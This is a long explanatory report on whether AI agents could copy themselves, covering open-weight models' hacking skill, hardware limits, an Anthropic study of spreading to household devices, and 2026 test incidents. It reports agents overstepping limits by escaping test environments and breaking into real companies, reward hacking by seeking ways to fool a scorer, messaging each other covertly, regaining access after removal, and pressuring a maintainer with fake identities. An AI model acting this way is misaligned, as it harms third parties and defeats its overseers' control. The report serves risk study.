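UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reaches a similar conclusion about short tasks but finds a larger gap on long ones. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but on cyber ranges it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In one range, The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

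AISI put the overall lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. Those results are still more relevant to self-replication.

### Stronger open-weight models since June

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never got as far as running an attacker's instructions, which the strongest models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

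Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was considerably better at writing exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that it produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 worth of computing. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. An open-weight model can therefore sometimes attack software even when the user has installed every available update. But these attacks required somebody to visit a web page, and they reached personal computers, which can rarely run GLM-5.3.

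GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but counting a scenario as completed after a single success is a lenient standard.

The model's safeguards were also weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison. However, CAISI had already checked GLM-5.2 for refusals on ten ExploitBench tasks and found none.

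The newest result, from December 8, is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5 came out. On one of the ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the end in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, one model could be considerably better than the other.

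Neither model completed Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's two Astra models took over. The best open-weight model is therefore close to the best closed models from June but clearly behind those from the autumn.

| Open-weight model | Released in 2026 | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | Opus 4.5, on short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on ranges | 4 to 7 months |
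| GLM-5.3 | August | Best closed models of early 2026, on combined benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October, weights in November | Mythos 5, on three ranges | 4 to 5 months |

The GLM-5.3 estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks. Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months on a set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. Open-weight models may be a little closer in general ability, where Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. But in May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models overall.

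### The memory that GLM-5.2 needs

According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. Holding them would require ten 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs, or 24 of the best gaming GPUs, which have 32 gigabytes each. The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on.

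GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it faster and cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce the memory requirement much, because the model uses different parameters for different tokens and all of them have to be kept in quickly accessible memory.

A suitable host would therefore usually be a server with eight or more large GPUs, or several smaller servers working together. Most such machines are in data centres, and their owners have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. None of the machines in the Toronto network could have held GLM-5.2, even if the five meant to have GPUs had actually had them. Copying the weights would also be slow, taking about 100 minutes at a steady one gigabit per second, compared with 16 minutes for the largest model in Palisade's experiment.

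Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would need about 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that hacks best, is a similar size, it is also one of the hardest to copy.

Better hacking doesn't always require a larger model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion parameters, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 320 billion. If either figure is right, Z.ai improved the model's hacking without making it bigger.

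In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75 percent OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before.

This estimate is more than a year old and measures general ability, not hacking. Epoch AI also warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. For example, a small model could answer science questions well but still lose track of an attack after a few hours.

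In a more recent forecast, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to fit on one gaming GPU in late 2027. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The forecast therefore implies a lag of about two years, at least twice Epoch AI's estimate.

For now, the more skilled an agent's model is, the fewer machines can hold it. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Palisade's experiment needed only one data-centre GPU and could break into machines with easily exploited flaws. An agent built on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack harder targets, but far fewer machines could hold a full copy. It could keep the model on a few captured servers and spread only its harness, as the Toronto worm did, but defenders who found those servers could disable every copy at once.

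### How developers guard closed weights

AI companies publish little about how they protect their models' weights. According to the podcast host Wiblin (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights as of May 2026. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of no such rule at Meta or xAI.

Under such a rule, an agent with one employee's permissions would have to deceive a second person or get around the approval system to copy the weights. It is not publicly known how difficult this would be, since a rule about who may open a file is little evidence of how well the system resists an attacker who ignores the rule.

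METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" that run without the company's knowledge, but would struggle to keep them going if the company investigated. Starting a rogue deployment is much easier than copying the model's weights out of the company and finding somewhere else to run them, because the deployment would run on the company's own computers. METR made its assessment before OpenAI and Anthropic released their strongest current models, so agents may now be better at both.

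A single theft or leak could in effect make a closed model open-weight, because whoever obtained the weights could pass them on. The model's size would still limit where it could run.

### Predicting when open-weight models will catch up

The simplest forecast adds the measured lag to the date of a closed model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, so a lag of four to seven months suggests that an open-weight model will first be able to take over a network like Zero Energy between January and April 2027.

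This method has worked at least once. Mythos 5 was released in June, so a lag of four to seven months would have put a comparable open-weight model between October and January, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in that period. However, AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

One successful forecast is not much of a track record, and small changes in method can produce very different forecasts. In mid-2026, the AI infrastructure company Doubleword extended a trend line from a single benchmark. On that trend, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones around December 3 (Doubleword, *Prediction*, 2026). The company cautioned that one benchmark could not give the whole picture. Five days after that date, AISI reported that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight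 and closed models had stayed roughly the same.

An open-weight model's lag is the age of the closed models it has matched, so it doesn't show how far ahead the newest closed models are. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on an index of general ability. It scored 51, while the best closed model available at the time scored 60. If closed models improve faster, the same lag in months covers a larger difference in skill. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

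*How far behind are open models?* points out an opposite bias, which makes open models' lag look longer than it is. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass a given score early by luck. A forecast also needs the lag behind today's closed models, which nobody can measure until an open-weight model catches up with them.

The gap could also change for technical reasons. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have been weak at exploits because it was trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation. If so, safeguards that stop closed models from answering hacking questions might also limit what other developers' models can learn from them.

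The lag between downloadable and leading models also depends on decisions about publishing weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model. The Trump administration also appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer that kept its next model closed could lengthen the lag immediately, but it could not recall weights people had already downloaded.

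## Anthropic's study of small models on household devices

Few computers can hold a model that needs ten data-centre GPUs. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for risky behaviour, looked at whether a much smaller model could spread through cheap household electronics. They concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Their experiments are good evidence that a capable model can run without expensive chips and that an agent can install a model on many kinds of machine, but weak evidence about hacking, because the devices in the only test of spreading required no login.

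The three main experiments used different models and different hardware, and no single run combined them.

| Experiment | Who set up the model | Model that ended up running | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 Android TV boxes | Ran at 0.39 tokens per second |
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine types of hardware | Worked on eight |
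| Spreading | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight simulated Android devices | Reached all eight in 4 of 5 trials |

### A model on fifteen TV boxes

The researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each, or about $825 in total. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little to run Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, so they split the model and ran a small piece on each box (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced one token every two and a half seconds.

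The boxes were slow partly because they worked in sequence. *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology channel 差评, points out that each box had to finish its part of the calculation before the next could start, so most of them were waiting most of the time.

At that speed, the boxes could generate about 34,000 tokens a day and would need about eight years to reach 100 million, AISI's limit for one attempt on The Last Ones. That estimate is somewhat too high, since much of the limit is used on text that the model reads, which usually goes faster than writing. Still, an agent this slow could not carry out a long attack in a reasonable time, so it would have to look for very easy targets.

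A copy spread over 15 devices is also fragile. If each box has a 95 percent chance of staying switched on and connected for a day, all 15 would do so only 46 percent of the time. The agent could keep spare boxes, but it would have to capture those too. Few households own 15 TV boxes, so the pieces of a copy would probably sit in different homes and exchange data over the internet, which would slow the model further.

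The researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes, so this experiment shows the hardware's capabilities but not an agent's ability to use that hardware.

A model that fits on a single cheap device is much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes running a Google model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This is only an anecdote about one model, but an agent that made such mistakes would be unlikely to complete the dozens of steps that replication takes.

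### Installing a model on unfamiliar machines

The second experiment did test an agent's skill. Zhou and Freeman had a model with 9 billion parameters try to set up inference, which means running a language model so that it answers prompts, on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. According to 差评, the agent was Qwen3.5-9B, the model it had to install was Llama 3.1 8B, and the hardware included Nvidia and AMD chips, Windows machines, and Macs.

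An ordinary worm runs only on the kinds of machine its makers prepared it for. An agent that can work out how to install a model on a new kind of machine would have many more potential hosts, and this experiment suggests that even a fairly small model can work this out.

In Palisade's study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 seldom made a working copy. One likely reason is that it had to move and start a model with 122 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Small weights are easier to transfer and fit into the memory of many more machines, so a small agent has an advantage in copying itself even if it is less skilled at everything else.

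The small models succeeded on eight types of hardware, but not on every attempt. Nolan reports that they completed the setup task 45 percent of the time in the first generation. When they left notes for later copies of themselves, the rate rose to as much as 84 percent in later generations.

The difference compounds over a chain of copies. If each generation gets one attempt, five successes in a row will happen about 2 percent of the time at a 45 percent success rate and about 42 percent of the time at 84 percent. The 42 percent figure is probably too high, because 84 percent is the highest rate among the later generations, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck.

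Notes let successive copies improve without any change to the weights. The agents in the Toronto worm also shared what they had learned, but they relied on copying tools that the researchers had built. An agent can write notes itself, so even one that nobody had designed as a worm could improve this way. However, later copies might also inherit mistaken notes.

### Eight simulated devices without a login

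The third experiment prompted most of the headlines. The researchers set up eight cloud computers behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device, and put a worm on one of them. Its task was to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each.

Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2 completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. 差评 counts 39 successful installations out of 40, so the remaining trial reached seven. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't combine them into the full process. Zhou and Freeman say that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete the whole process.

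However, each simulated device had an open debugging port that required no login. The agent had to find the devices, but it could get in without exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or tricking anyone. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. The researchers therefore consider the result an upper bound on how often such an agent would succeed in the real world.

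The test involved no login, which is the most important fact about the study for a question about hacking skills. In the Toronto experiment, only 44 percent of attempted break-ins succeeded. At that rate, GLM-5.2 would have made about 17 installations on the first try instead of 39. It might have done better than that, because it is probably better at hacking than the small model in the Toronto worm, but this test can't show how much better.

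In a second large simplification, GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). It installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices and never copied its own weights, so the test, like Palisade's runs with closed models, was not self-replication in the strict sense.

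Switching off GLM-5.2's server would also have stopped the spread in Zhou and Freeman's test, a weakness that the imagined worm would not have. They warn that defenders would struggle to stop a replicator on household devices because no single switch would turn off every copy.

A version without the server would need a model small enough to run on the devices and good enough to finish the task, and the study did not find one. The models that could plausibly run on such hardware failed to complete the chain, and storing GLM-5.2's weights at one byte per parameter would take all the memory of nearly 190 TV boxes.

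### How realistic an open device is

Leaving the devices open was somewhat realistic. Household devices have often shipped with weak security, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. The Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked devices) infected more than two million of them, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. An agent that attacked only such devices might need very little hacking skill.

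But Kimwolf also shows that ordinary malware can already take over these devices. The advantage of an AI-driven worm would be that it could adapt when a prepared attack fails, for example because the manufacturer has closed the port. Zhou and Freeman's hardware experiment suggests that agents can adapt when installing a model, but their spreading experiment did not test whether agents can adapt when breaking in.

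Palisade's experiment covers part of that gap. In it, Qwen3.6-27B, also a fairly small model, broke into machines and copied its weights onto them, but the flaws were planted and every machine had a data-centre GPU. So small models have shown some ability to break into expensive hardware and copy themselves onto it, and some ability to install models on other kinds of hardware. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a small model breaks into cheap devices, runs on them and keeps spreading.

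### The objections of Kurtzer and others

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, argued on X that the agents had not replicated themselves, hacked anything or shown any agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly instructed to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

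Kurtzer is right about the hacking. An agent that gets in through an open port has shown that it can find and use the port, which is a small part of what an intruder must be able to do to break into most computers.

The objection about the instruction to spread is weaker, because the study tested whether small models can spread, not whether they would do so on their own initiative. It gives no reason to think they would, but its main claim doesn't depend on that.

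The same is largely true of the software that launched the agents, since someone has to start the first agent in any experiment. The objection would be stronger if the software also started the agent on each new device, because a worm outside the laboratory would have to do that itself.

Under the strict definition, Kurtzer is right that the experiments showed no self-replication, though the best reason is that GLM-5.2 installed a different model and stayed on its own server. The claim does not hold for all small open-weight models, given what Qwen3.6-27B did at Palisade.

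Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the missing login and the separate server in the study, which partly answers the criticism. Saxton quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Kurtzer and the researchers therefore agree on most of the facts about the test, but disagree about whether those facts justify a public warning that small models may be months away from self-replicating. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took a more favourable view and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

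The missing login doesn't affect the results on TV boxes and unfamiliar hardware, because neither experiment tested breaking into a machine. It also doesn't affect the finding about notes, which concerns setting up a model. The claim that GLM-5.2 can complete the whole process holds only when the device is already open and the model is running elsewhere. The warning about household devices is a prediction that the experiments make more plausible but don't confirm.

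### A worm that doubles in days

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on household devices would take days to double in number. Stanciuc estimates a day or more for each copy. Both estimates are for a worm that does not exist yet. The spreading experiment is a poor guide to its speed because GLM-5.2 ran on a server.

A rough calculation suggests that self-replication on the 15 TV boxes would be slow. If an agent needed 30 steps to copy itself, as some did in the first Fudan study, and wrote 500 tokens at each step, the writing alone would take nearly 11 hours. Reading, transferring the weights and failed attempts would add to that time.

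Growing from one device to two million, about the size of Kimwolf, requires 21 doublings, which would take three weeks at one doubling a day or nine weeks at one every three days. By contrast, copies doubled about every 53 minutes in Palisade's upper-limit projection.

Slow growth helps defenders. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, it grows by about 26 percent a day, so removing a little over a fifth of them each day would stop the growth. But almost nobody monitors a TV box. An owner might notice only a slower picture, and many cheap devices get few security updates.

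Internet providers are in a better position to act. Stanciuc reports that they could spot a spreading model by the large files passing between devices that usually have no contact, and could then quarantine infected customers. Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm could avoid some of this traffic by downloading its weights from a public site each time. But the site's operator could then notice and block the downloads, which would bring back a central point of control.

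Such a network would also have modest computing power. By the figure Stanciuc reports, a network the size of Kimwolf, with two million hijacked devices, would have about as much as 40 H100s. Palisade used two H100s to run each copy of its largest model, so the network would have roughly enough computing power for 20 copies. The devices could still do the kinds of damage that ordinary botnets do, but they would be poorly suited to running an agent that needed to reason extensively about its next target.

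### The forecast for the end of 2026

The researchers predict that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. According to Nolan, they estimated when one would catch up from how quickly small, freely available models had improved. The forecast assumes that this rate of improvement will continue. Zhou and Freeman call it a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index.

The forecast is about when small models will be capable enough. The researchers say only that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". The subheading of Stanciuc's article blurs this distinction by saying that self-spreading AI could arrive this year.

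Older estimates partly support the date. GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Adding Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a gaming GPU gives a date between June and December 2026. Osman's forecast of late 2027 is about a year later, a large disagreement for a forecast that covers less than three months.

General ability may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. Small models already do many of the individual steps but lack the reliability to do them all in a row. A developer can raise a small model's benchmark scores without improving this reliability very much.

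Inkling 2 Mini, a Thinking Machines model released since the study, illustrates the problem. It has 26 billion parameters, the same number as the model on the TV boxes. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that it beats Qwen3.8-27B, another small model, on most published coding benchmarks. But it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work because it read the code without editing any files. An agent that inspected a new device but didn't install anything would fail in the same way.

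Neither result settles whether a small model can match GLM-5.2 at replication. That would require running the same test on a small model. With only weeks of 2026 left, there appears to be no public result showing a small model completing it. The forecast could still be right, possibly about a model that nobody has tested yet.

Some household hardware is much faster than TV boxes. Inkling 2 Mini generates about 200 tokens per second on two older gaming GPUs, roughly 500 times the speed of the 15 boxes. An agent on gaming computers could therefore attempt much longer attacks, although it would find fewer of these computers than cheap devices, and they might be better protected.

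If a small model matches GLM-5.2 on the original test, the result will show that it can coordinate the copying on devices that are already open. To test the rest of the prediction, each device would have to require a login, and the agent would have to run on the hardware it captures.

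## Break-ins at real organizations during tests in 2026

The experiments described so far used machines that researchers had set up as targets. In 2026, AI models also broke into companies that had no part in any test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed such break-ins between July and September, and AISI reported that models it was testing had tried to attack real people and projects. These incidents show that leading models can break into real networks and take control of parts of them. No published account appears to describe a model copying its own weights.

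### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents should have been isolated while OpenAI tested them on ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking tasks in its products. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

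The assignment didn't include attacking other companies. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used that service to leave messages for one another, although each agent was supposed to work alone.

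METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

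The agents started with Hugging Face users' login details that were already exposed on the internet, then found flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

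Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an AI agent system was responsible, but didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on July 19 and linked it to the breach the next day.

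Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. On June 27, for example, an alert led staff to agents misusing the package service, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The investigators' figures are approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach, so the details of what the agents being tested reached come from OpenAI.

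### Claude models with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs, found three incidents, and described them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth among runs that the first search had missed, and disclosed it on September 9. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

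All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular had built. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and they didn't limit where it could look for the flag. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, didn't have to break out of its test environment.

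| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs, and reached a database of production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
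| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it decided that the target was real |

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic could reach two of the victims of the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything before it contacted them. Anthropic itself did not find the Opus 4.6 incident, which took place in January, until seven months later.

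### The cases at Meta, Google and AISI

The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a vulnerability in an outside service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access. Irregular described this as the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier and said that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the hacked company's internal systems.

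Google's case became public in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies. Google confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems during tests. The number of companies alone is not evidence of how difficult they were to attack.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe the task could not be solved within its intended scope.

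In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no real-world harm, but it thought several cases had come close to causing some, because human vigilance had stopped the agents and no technical barrier would have done so reliably.

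### How well defended the targets were

The companies that Claude entered seem to have had weak defences, at least in the parts it attacked. Anthropic reports that in the first three incidents Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Irregular's description of the Meta case suggests something similar. The incidents therefore aren't evidence that the models can break into a well-defended company, but they do show that neglected systems are easy to find on the real internet and that an agent can spend hours in them without the owner noticing.

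Anthropic's internal research model is particularly relevant because it found its own victim, which Palisade's agents never had to do. It searched thousands of real targets and found one it could enter. The search would have been much harder if the model had needed a machine with a GPU.

Hugging Face was a more demanding target. The agents had to find flaws that the company didn't know about, combine them with stolen credentials, and then move through several parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". That reasonably describes the later stages of the attack, which went far beyond guessing a password. But the exposed login details made the start easier, and a platform that processes files from the public probably offers more ways in than most companies.

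The attack was also a large collective effort. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 on the message board were a small share of them. Wijk and colleagues think the group got further in its attempts to cheat than a single agent of similar ability probably could have, even with a long time to work. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances.

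Sharing also helped weaker agents. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's Zero Energy range, but one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production machine by reproducing a method that another agent had found. Hugging Face's access controls stopped it when it tried to go further into the network.

A self-replicating agent would find it hard to assemble such a group. OpenAI's agents all ran on OpenAI's own hardware, which gave them far more computing power than a few captured servers could. An agent that had just escaped would have to attack its first targets almost alone, and the Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about what an agent could do in that situation.

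Nobody knows how often agents fail against real targets, because failed attempts are easier to miss. People noticed the reported incidents mostly because agents had got in or their activity had set off an alarm. Palisade and the Toronto group could calculate success rates from their experiments, but nobody can do that from these incidents.

### Which requirements for replication the agents met

The agents met most of the requirements for breaking in. The evidence about the rest of a replicating agent's work is much thinner.

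| Requirement | What happened in the incidents |
|---|---|
| Find a weak target | An Anthropic research model found one after scanning about 9,000 |
| Get in | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems |
| Gain control and reach further machines | OpenAI's agents did both at Hugging Face |
| Open accounts and get money | Mythos 5 opened accounts but failed to get money |
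| Obtain guarded weights | No reported case |
| Move and run weights | No reported case |
| Keep access | About two days at Hugging Face, and nine days inside OpenAI's network |

The row on accounts and money comes from the incident with the malicious package. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with the site where it published the package, and the email provider required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, including looking for cryptocurrency, but all of them failed. It then found a free email service and used that instead. RepliBench had tested similar skills against simulated services, whereas this incident provides rare evidence from the real internet. An agent that had to rent GPUs every month couldn't have worked around a lack of money so easily.

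In the same incident, one upload led to Claude's code running on 15 machines, but this was not replication. The code was an ordinary malicious program that contained no model, and none of those machines could have continued the attack without Claude.

Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the first three incidents. OpenAI mentions weights only when it describes how its staff secured them afterwards. Its agents moved other files, but the largest for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes. The biggest model that Palisade's agents copied had weights about 160 times that size.

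The models didn't copy themselves, but this is weak evidence that they couldn't have. They were trying to capture flags, solve ranges or fool a scorer, and a second copy of their weights wouldn't have helped much with any of these. OpenAI's agents could also ask for help from hundreds of others that were already running.

The most worrying evidence about guarded weights comes from OpenAI's own network. On July 19, agents there read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They also used a recently published flaw to take control of a machine, and became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI does not report whether any of this could have given them access to a model's weights. But the agents got deep into a leading AI developer's research systems, where an agent trying to steal a closed model would have to begin.

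OpenAI's response that day was also slow compared with the agents. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, but staff did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In between, the agents read the secrets, took over the machine and created a new administrator account.

### How long the agents kept their access

The agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 until July 13, when the company cut them off. The cutoff barely tested whether they could resist removal, because many of their runs had ended by the morning of July 12, and the remaining agents were starting to give up after finding nothing useful about the scorer.

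The agents lasted longer inside OpenAI, where they became administrators of the package service on June 26 and created an account for later use. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, after the agents' heavy use made it fail. It fixed the flaw they had used and brought a rebuilt version online the next day. By July 8, agents had found another way to reach the internet through the service, and by July 13 they were administrators again. On July 19, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

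This is the strongest evidence of persistence, as usually defined, in any of the incidents, because agents came back after defenders had tried to remove them. But OpenAI kept starting new agents next to the service they had broken into, and a replicating agent would have no one to restart it once all its copies had been shut down.

AISI saw a small example of this. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. In both cases, one agent's work remained after its run ended, though no weights were copied, much as notes helped later copies in Zhou and Freeman's experiments.

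### Recklessness and deception

Anthropic at first considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. But after a closer look, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless, meaning that they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. It also concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

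The change rested partly on an experiment with the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers edited what the model had seen and restarted it at various points in the run. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the real incident but continued the attack in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

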